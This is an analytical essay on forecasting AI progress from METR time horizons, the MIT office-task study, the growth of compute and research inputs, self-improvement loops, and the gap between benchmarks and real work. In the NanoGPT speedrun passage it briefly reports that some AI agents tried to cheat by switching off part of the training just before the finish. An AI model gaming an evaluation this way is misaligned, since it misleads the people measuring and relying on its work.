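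Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. In the older METR data, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a risk of failure that rises during a task. In the newer data, nine out of ten did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The results also rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and they could just mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time. If the risk does rise, cutting long jobs into short pieces and checking each one would raise reliability faster than expected from the trend line. Testing this would require giving models the same task at several lengths, which METR hasn't done.

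### Crashing waves and rising tides

Most office work, unlike METR's tasks, doesn't have answers that a program can check, so Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge the answers in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed.

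Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The July 2026 version of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings.

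Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of acceptable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at that pace, the rate will reach 88% to 97% for most of the tasks by 2030, depending on their length. For answers better than an average worker's, they project 78% to 91%.

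Mertens and colleagues describe two ways AI might spread through work, which they call a crashing wave and a rising tide. In a crashing wave, models nearly always succeed on short tasks and nearly always fail on long ones, with a steep drop in between. Each new model moves the drop to longer tasks, so people whose tasks are just beyond it soon see AI go from nearly always failing at them to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success depends only slightly on task length, and each new model does a little better on tasks of every length. Workers then have more warning, but switching to longer tasks protects them less.

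The odds of success fall more slowly with task length on the MIT tasks than on METR's. On the MIT tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. When the researchers applied the same method to METR's data, the drop was 1.08. The next table shows what those slopes mean for a model that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Success with METR's slope | Success with the MIT slope |
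|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 37% |

The MIT results clearly resemble a rising tide, but success on METR's tasks also rises more gradually than the image of a crashing wave suggests. For a model like Opus 4.6, going from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length takes about ten and a half doublings of the time horizon, or more than three years at METR's latest pace.

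The slope also determines how much shorter tasks improve reliability. With METR's slope they do improve it, but the tasks must be much shorter, while on the MIT tasks shortening hardly helps. The study's equation for the best models implies that in August 2025 they could reach 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes, yet would still succeed half the time on tasks of more than 1,000 hours. The second figure is not credible, because it lies far beyond the longest tasks in the data, but the calculation shows why a time horizon is a poor summary when success barely depends on length.

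### A 2.7-month doubling time and ten points a year

Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of tasks the best models can complete at any given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6 months. But on tasks of a fixed length, the success rate rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, so the short doubling time does not by itself show that AI will soon do nearly all office work.

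Both figures are correct, and the flat slope explains the difference. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, so a doubling lowers them by 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.08. A model that can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor could has therefore gained only 0.08 log-odds. A doubling time of 2.7 months gives 4.4 doublings a year, which add 0.36 log-odds and raise a model's success rate from 60% to 68%. With METR's slope, the same doubling time would raise it to 86%.

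The slope of 0.27 describes all 41 models. For the best models alone, the slope is 0.31 and the log-odds rose by 0.41 a year. Together, these reproduce the doubling time of 2.7 months almost exactly. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate, because when the curve is nearly flat, a very slight rise gives an extremely short doubling time even though AI can do hardly any more work.

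The doubling time can be misleading, as the study's own results at stricter standards show. It is 2.7 months for acceptable answers and 1.6 months for better-than-average answers, so AI seems to be improving faster at the higher standard. But the failure rate falls more slowly at that standard, halving every 3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with every 2.2 to 2.8 years for acceptable answers.

Starting from a 70% success rate at the end of 2025 and adding 0.36 log-odds a year illustrates how long near-perfect reliability would take to reach, but it is not a forecast.

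| Date | Log-odds | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.85 | 70% |
| End of 2026 | 1.21 | 77% |
| End of 2028 | 1.93 | 87% |
| Mid-2030 | 2.47 | 92% |
| Spring of 2036 | 4.60 | 99% |

At the best models' rate of 0.41 a year, success reaches 94% in mid-2030 and 99% in early 2035. Mertens and colleagues similarly suggest that AI could come close to perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, though they call such long projections much less certain. Going from 70% to 90% takes less than four years in this calculation, and going from 90% to 99% takes almost seven. Failures become so rare that a customer might barely notice the second improvement, but it could determine whether a firm can stop checking the work.

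### Limits of the MIT study

The study covers only tasks that AI could plausibly help with. GPT-4 rejected about 37% of the tasks in O\*NET, mostly physical ones, so a success rate of 70% doesn't mean that AI can do 70% of all work. Each example was also self-contained, so no model had to find a missing file, use a company's software or ask a colleague what the client wanted. Steps like these are much of what makes office work difficult, so an AI that does well on the examples might do much worse in an ordinary office.

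Success also depended on the raters' judgment. They had to guess what a manager would accept, without seeing what happened when someone used the answer. This could matter most for long tasks, because a person can easily tell whether a 700-word answer to a week-long problem reads well but would need much longer to check whether it is right. If raters missed more errors in long tasks than in short ones, the measured curve would be flatter than the true one. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have had the opposite effect by hurting answers that needed more space, though 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

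The raters also estimated the task lengths, and errors in those estimates flatten the curve too. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a slope like METR's would look like theirs only if the typical error were a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. The noise that METR measured in its researchers' guesses supports this view, because it implies a typical error of about a factor of two. Errors of that size probably explain some of the gap between the slopes, but not most of it.

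Flat curves have also appeared elsewhere. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate, although a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. Fithian and Nguyen mention that METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it when it tested models on video understanding. The strong link between length and difficulty in METR's own software tasks may be the exception.

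The share of acceptable answers also varied between occupations, from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, where the study included only the tasks with a large written part. Longer tasks had clearly lower success rates in 11 of the 22 job families, but length made no detectable difference in the others, including legal work. A single national date for 90% success would hide gaps of several years between professions.

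The slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, almost the same as the average for all jobs and only about a quarter of METR's. So the gap between the two studies probably has little to do with software being unusual. The kind of task is a more likely cause. The models METR tested had to produce something that works when a program tests it, while those in the MIT study only had to write an answer that an experienced worker would accept. Economic forecasters need to know which kind of task is closer to the work they are forecasting.

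Mertens and colleagues describe their projection for 2030 as an upper bound because they expect the growth in computing power behind recent progress to slow. That holds only if AI doesn't improve faster than it did between mid-2024 and August 2025, when the study's newest models came out. METR's doubling time has since shortened, though on different tasks. A change in pace would shift the date when models gain the last few percentage points far more than the date when they gain the next few. Starting from 70% at the end of 2025, models that gained 0.72 log-odds a year, twice the study's rate, would reach 99% in early 2031. At half the study's rate, they would reach it in 2046.

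## What must keep growing for the trend to continue

Models improve because developers buy more computing power, hire more researchers and find better training methods. A trend line drawn against release dates leaves out these causes, so it can't allow for the slower growth in computing power that Mertens and colleagues expected. Ho and colleagues admit that their forecast for 2028 has the same weakness and would miss a slowdown in whatever drives the trend.

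All of these inputs have diminishing returns. Suppose a developer needs four times as much computing power to double its models' time horizon. If it quadruples its computing power every year, the horizon doubles every year and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If it only doubles its computing power every year, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, quadrupling it takes two years, so the horizon doubles every two years.

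Adding a fixed amount of computing power each year slows the trend much more. If the developer starts with one unit and adds three every year, it has 4 units after one year, 16 after five and 64 after 21. The first doubling of the horizon then takes one year, the second takes four and the third takes sixteen, so the trend continues at the same pace only while the inputs grow exponentially.

### How fast the inputs are growing

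These inputs have kept growing so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much each one grows in a year. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. The total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 between 2023 and 2025. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, has roughly tripled each year for pretraining, the first stage of training. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year.

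Efficiency depends partly on the other inputs, because researchers have to find the improvements. In fields from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research effort grows about threefold a year, the same rate as efficiency. A company with 3,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 729,000 after five years, so staff numbers can't grow at that rate for long.

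Training compute has also grown faster than the stock of chips. This can continue for a while, because in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If compute for final runs grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and total research compute by 3.3, final runs will use all of the research compute in about seven and a half years, and experiments will run short of compute well before then.

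Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. Judging by revenue, capital looks like the least pressing of the three. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of the rise comes from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up a growing share of the total. But developers still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so compute growth depends on what investors expect AI to earn. This makes some economic forecasts partly circular. A forecaster who extends the capability trend to predict a large economic effect already assumes that investors will keep funding the trend, and investors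 may stop if the effect comes late.

### What slower growth would do to the doubling time

Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that link compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale. They treat efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, so that doubling either one adds about 4.5 points. The index then rises each year by

6.5 × (ln *a* + ln *c*)

where *a* is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows in a year and *c* the factor by which training compute grows. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 4.5, the formula gives 17 points a year, close to the 16 points a year by which the index rose between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, passes on a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Together they imply a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's latest figure for the 50% horizon.

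The match is partly luck, since a tenfold annual efficiency gain would have given 25 points. The calculation still helps show how sensitive the doubling time is.

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Index points per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 3 times | 16.9 | 3.5 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 11.6 | 5.2 months |
| None | 3 times | 7.1 | 8.4 months |
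| None | 1.4 times | 2.4 | 25 months |

The last row accounts for the compute that experiments need. It assumes that all compute stops growing while staff still triple every year, and that staff make up a third of research effort, in line with an estimate that a third of the cost of training models goes on salaries. Nobody expects compute to stop growing completely, and efficiency growth would take some years to slow this much. But the difference between the last two rows is large, so a forecaster who assumes that better algorithms will make up for scarce chips has to explain how researchers would get enough compute for their experiments.

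In an earlier projection, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) used a simpler link between compute and time horizons. They found that both had grown by a factor of three to four a year, which suggests that the horizon is roughly proportional to training compute. On that assumption, halving compute's growth rate on a logarithmic scale would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from about six and a half months to thirteen. But a 3.6-month doubling time means the horizon grows tenfold a year, and there is no sign that training compute has sped up to match, so something else must have contributed since 2024.

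The most likely candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Developers used it to create reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and traced it to these models. Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny part of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than they could buy chips. If it starts at 1% of all training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, its share rises to about 3%, 11% and 37% over three years. In the fourth year, tenfold growth would require more than the total, so from then on reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute.

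One forecast from early 2026 therefore put the doubling time back at seven months by the end of the year. METR's November update does not show this. The slowdown may still come later, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute reinforcement learning now uses. Even if it does, the gains so far will remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, time horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend.

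A temporary increase in training compute might also explain the one-time jump that some readers see with Anthropic's Mythos models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Mythos Preview with more compute than its usual trend would predict, in which case the faster pace could be temporary.

### Cheaper old results, dearer new ones

Cunningham and colleagues note that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 per year. So the same level of skill takes less compute each year, while the first model to reach a new level needs more than any before it. An economic forecast should account for both trends, because a firm can buy a skill only after some developer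 has paid to reach it, and will often wait until the price has dropped.

There is less evidence on the cost of running frontier models. Newer models can be cheaper for the same work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 takes 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 on average for similar performance, and scores twice as high on one benchmark at a lower cost per task. METR's time horizon doesn't help much in tracking this cost because it doesn't fully specify how much an AI may spend on a task compared with a person. A longer horizon could therefore partly reflect higher spending.

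In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers, each spending that amount, achieve the same improvement on a problem. In the invented example below, human work costs $2,500 for each 1% of improvement.

| Money spent | Improvement by people | Improvement by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
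| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. On smaller budgets, it achieves more than people would for the same money because it finds the easy improvements quickly. On larger budgets, people achieve more. A sensible manager would still stop the agent well before $3,000. Its first 1% improvement costs $1,000, which is $1,500 less than people would cost, but the next 0.2% costs $2,000, and people could do that for $500.

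METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two prolific contributors told METR that a 1% speed-up takes them roughly 16 hours. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then had AI agents work alone from the March 2026 record in six runs, each with a budget of about $10,000.

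The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the results again. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the stronger models' changes good enough to use, though he thought most only adjusted settings. The Decoder reports that some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish. Volunteers have contributed about $250,000 worth of work, so even the best agent could replace only a little over 1% of it before people became cheaper.

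In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, because the agents could use four servers of AI chips continuously. Even if the AI model were free to run, most $10,000 runs would still cost at least $7,000. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but doubts that a better one would have produced much larger speed-ups.

These results understate what AI adds to research in two ways. METR tested agents working alone, although researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and it didn't test the models released that summer, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The results could also overstate AI's contribution, because the developers haven't disclosed whether they trained on the speedrun. The price of human improvements is uncertain as well. If people needed $5,000 for each 1%, the invented agent's horizon would more than double, to about $6,800, assuming its gains rose evenly between $3,000 and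 $10,000. But its improvement at that point would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%, so the size of the gain is more reliable than the dollar figure.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

Work by AI assistants, an input that has started to grow very quickly, could offset slower growth in staff. METR's November study found that Anthropic's benchmark progress was running at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and Infobae reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the speed-up comes from the use of AI. METR regards the 80% as very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

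The 1.9 is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, so its speed-up would exaggerate the industry's. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Rodriguez reports on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Ord also gets 1.4 when he treats the Mythos models as a one-time jump.

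Rodriguez also reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the benchmark scores were never the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part the public can see. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his promise that the company will publish its own analysis. Until then, the strongest support for the 80% depends on METR's judgement.

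The company's staff report much higher figures, but these are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because a person's own speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did on average in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026) argues that researchers' total output has therefore more than doubled, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. AI often writes longer code than people do, and if half the new lines were padding, engineers would be shipping only four times as much useful code.

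The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano explain the acceleration differently. In Naam's summary, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of it, and they leave open how much AI contributed. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute. Spending also buys staff, experiments and the computing power to run AI assistants. OpenAI, for instance, said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An economist could count that as more spending, while METR could count the same money as a contribution from AI. If better models cause the speed-up, it can continue on the same budget, but if it needs ever more computing power to run them, it will end when the budget stops growing.

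### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next.

Cunningham and colleagues break that loop into three links: how much algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort, how much research effort responds to better AI, and how much AI improves when efficiency rises. Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The product of the three elasticities is the strength of the loop. If staff and compute stop growing, progress keeps accelerating when the product is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

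They estimate the first link at 1, because efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and the third at 6.5. For the loop's strength to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point on the capabilities index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that this gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

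In the model's long run, a loop of 0.6 multiplies the growth in efficiency that comes from staff and experiments by 1/(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5. AI could therefore speed up research substantially, as METR found at Anthropic, without being able to keep the trend going alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds something similar in a different model, where rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. In that model, the loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, so a smooth trend isn't proof that the threshold is far away.

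The estimate of 0.6 is rough, and one plausible change reverses the conclusion. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while research effort tripled, the first link is 2.1 instead of 1. Better AI would then need to raise research productivity by only 7% per point, so 9% is enough. But if research effort has grown much more than threefold, and OpenAI's 100-fold figure is a hint that it has, the first link is weaker and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

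The loop can also weaken as it runs. If training a model has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, even making that step free only halves the cost of training. The gains then stop until AI learns to improve the other step. On a chart, this growth spurt looks like an acceleration while it lasts. METR did not expect a shortage of compute, data or ideas to hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of these limits changed several times during the study.

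The skills that drive the loop may also be narrow. AI could become very good at making training cheaper, where a program can quickly check each result, while improving slowly at work without such checks. Cunningham and colleagues show that research could then accelerate without economic output accelerating to match. Anthropic's index has the same bias because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement. The index could also understate the improvement. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have hardly sped up, even as models help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

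## How benchmark tasks differ from paid work

Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to verify, as benchmarks often do. A benchmark has to produce a score, so its designers choose work that a program can check, but employers also pay for a great deal of work that can't be checked this way. Forecasters therefore have to estimate how well success on a benchmark carries over to paid work.

### What a test leaves out

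Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, in the newsletter Transformer, quotes five differences that METR's researchers listed between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which rules out most open-ended work. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake. The setting rarely changes unless the model changes it. Lee adds that workers often have to find out what the task is, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

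| Feature of the test | What paid work adds | Likely error in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| A program scores the answer | Qualities that only a person can judge | Too early |
| The goal is clear from the start | Finding out what the client wants | Too early |
| The model works alone | Handovers, negotiation, waiting for replies | Too early |
| Mistakes cost little | Errors that ruin the whole job | Too early |
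| Human times come from newcomers | Staff who know the work and do it faster | Too early |
| The model gets no feedback | A reviewer who can ask for changes | Too late |

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a post by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes one METR task with a very clear goal. The programmer must match payments across time zones and currencies and avoid processing any of them twice. People took 23 hours 37 minutes on average, working from a 3,000-word specification. In a company, someone would first have to learn those rules from the finance department. If that took an analyst 16 hours, an AI that did all the programming would do only 60% of a 40-hour job.

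A test's designers also usually know that each task has a solution, an assurance paid researchers don't have. According to The Decoder, the volunteers on the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

Using newcomers' times can produce a large error. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay the forecast by about a year. But the real delay may be shorter, because the AI also starts each test without background, and a firm could give it past decisions and documentation.

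Witkin's strongest evidence on realism comes from METR's own "messiness scores", which rate tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. He is right that those tasks are closer to ordinary work, but a low average success rate can't replace a time horizon, because some of the failures are due to length if messy tasks also take people longer. The 30% figure also covers only models from early 2025 and before, so we can't use it to tell whether success is rising more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

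He also criticises the data on how long the tasks took people. For the original 170-task suite, METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of the longer tasks, about three per task, from people it had found mainly through its employees' professional networks. He argues that paying them by the hour gave them a reason to work slowly.

METR's bonuses weaken that argument. Anyone who succeeded earned an extra half of the hourly rate for each hour of the group's average time, and the fastest person earned a further full hourly rate for each of those hours. At $100 an hour and an average of four hours, a contractor who dawdles for an extra hour earns $100, plus about $17 because the higher average raises the success bonus. But the delay may forfeit the $400 speed bonus. With three people on a task, an average contractor has a one-in-three chance of that bonus, worth about $133, so the two incentives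 roughly cancel out. Any remaining error that the tasks share would barely change the doubling time.

Memorised answers could also make the trend line too steep, if newer models have seen more of the public tasks and solutions than older ones. Witkin identified 35 of the task families in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks on Claude Opus 4.6, but those checks covered only that model.

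Marcus and Davis call the human-time scale arbitrary. They suggest that someone could build two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. The MIT study of office tasks supports them, since it found only a weak link between task length and AI success. But METR's trend has predicted results on its own kind of software task reasonably well, erring mostly by being too low, so their conclusion that nobody can use the chart to predict future AI is too strong. Their objection applies fully when a forecaster reads "16 hours" as 16 hours of any work.

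An economic forecast depends most on whether the gap between test and job stays the same size. A constant gap delays every forecast date by the same amount, but a widening gap also makes the slope wrong. Automatic scoring is the benchmark feature most likely to widen the gap, because developers also need checkable answers for training. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If horizons double every four months for checkable work and every eight months for other work, they grow 64-fold and 8-fold respectively over two years.

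### When people judge the results

METR used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bug fixes, to measure what automatic scoring misses. Four maintainers from three of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and decided whether they would accept each one. *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, reports that maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests, citing code quality and broken project conventions. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, since they approved only about two thirds of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually accepted.

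If half of the passing fixes were also unacceptable at the benchmark's best score of 80.9%, models would have acceptable fixes for only about 40% of the tasks. The difference is 1.8 units of log-odds, or nearly two years of progress for the hypothetical model family. In practice the loss is smaller, because a maintainer would normally return a fix with comments, and METR gave the models no chance to revise. A fix that needs ten minutes of tidying is also worth far more than one that doesn't work.

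OpenAI's GDPval, released in autumn 2025, extends beyond software to cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original results, matched or beat the person in just under 48% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in about 39%.

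The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 did on 1.7%.

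Within about a month, one model scored 39% on one sample of paid work and 1.7% on another. The gap is 3.6 units of log-odds, or more than three and a half years of progress for the invented model family. GDPval tasks are shorter and include the necessary background in the request. Many of the freelance projects require video, 3D designs or several matching files. Both scores predate GPT-6 Astra and are poor guides to what the best models can do now, but they show how much a forecast can depend on which jobs a test includes.

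In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on tasks that require judgment. The models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal summarizes the results more harshly, saying that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

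The change from "clearly below" to "borderline" suggests that judgment is improving, but a forecaster can't extrapolate a date from two verbal grades. The grades have no unit, and nobody knows how many more steps separate a borderline proposal from one that METR would use. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The checkable half of the update does have a doubling time, so forecasters will naturally quote it.

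### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build AI can also look at how often their own staff's requests succeed, as OpenAI did in September 2026. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task in researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, the success rate rose for several ranges of task length. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

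OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which can distort the success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. People may be more likely to leave without comment when a session is failing, which would make the published rate too high.

In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents' unaided success rate in October was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September, it had announced that it had an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These statements are compatible because a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail at most half-day ones. A forecaster who takes the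 announcement to mean that agents can do all such tasks would place them years ahead of what the data support.

The success rate also varies with the kind of work. Three of the figures below come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and the others from OpenAI's summary.

| Kind of research task | Agents' unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
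| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Code for serving models to users | 25% |

Google published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, according to Naam. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

### Testing Naam's argument

Naam compares these records with benchmark-based time horizons, which he gets from the rule of thumb linking the Epoch Capabilities Index to the 80% time horizon. From the companies' charts, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based horizons are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly misrepresent what AI can do in real work.

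As a rough check, METR's formula fitted to OpenAI's two October success rates gives a slope of 0.66 and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure, but partly by luck. He had raised OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools, and the formula includes no such allowance. It also extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to a few minutes.

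The allowance matters because some requests fail no matter how capable the model is. For example, no model can fix a bug that doesn't exist. The next table shows the formula refitted after removing different shares of these impossible requests from both October groups.

| Share of requests that no model could complete | 80% horizon | Benchmark-based horizon, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 min | 32 |
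| 10% | 26 min | 20 |
| 20% | 44 min | 12 |

Even if a fifth of requests were impossible, the benchmark would imply an 80% horizon 12 times as long as the real one. Most of the remaining gap could come from the estimates of how long people take. OpenAI describes task length only as the estimated time a person would take. If its classifier estimated times for the company's own researchers, and they are ten times as fast as METR's contractors, the last row's 44 minutes would be more than seven hours on METR's scale, close to the nine hours that the benchmarks imply.

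The two corrections would explain the whole gap only if both were near their maximum, so part of the gap is probably real. The explanation also matters less to an economist than to someone judging METR's chart, because a firm that replaces its staff's work saves the hours its staff would have spent, however long a newcomer would have taken. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest pace.

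Naam also argues that the gap is growing, but this part of his case is weaker. The slow growth he found at OpenAI covers only June to October, a little more than one doubling. OpenAI also found that its researchers delegated longer and more high-level work as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this change, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

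In an invented example, a team gives an agent only three-hour tasks, some routine and some unusual.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Success on unusual tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are routine | 80% | 30% |
| Overall success | 50% | 45% |

The agent improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but its overall success rate fell because the team gave it harder work. Success rates also look too high because people don't give an agent the tasks they expect it to fail. Company data can therefore overstate how much work AI can do now and understate how fast that amount is growing.

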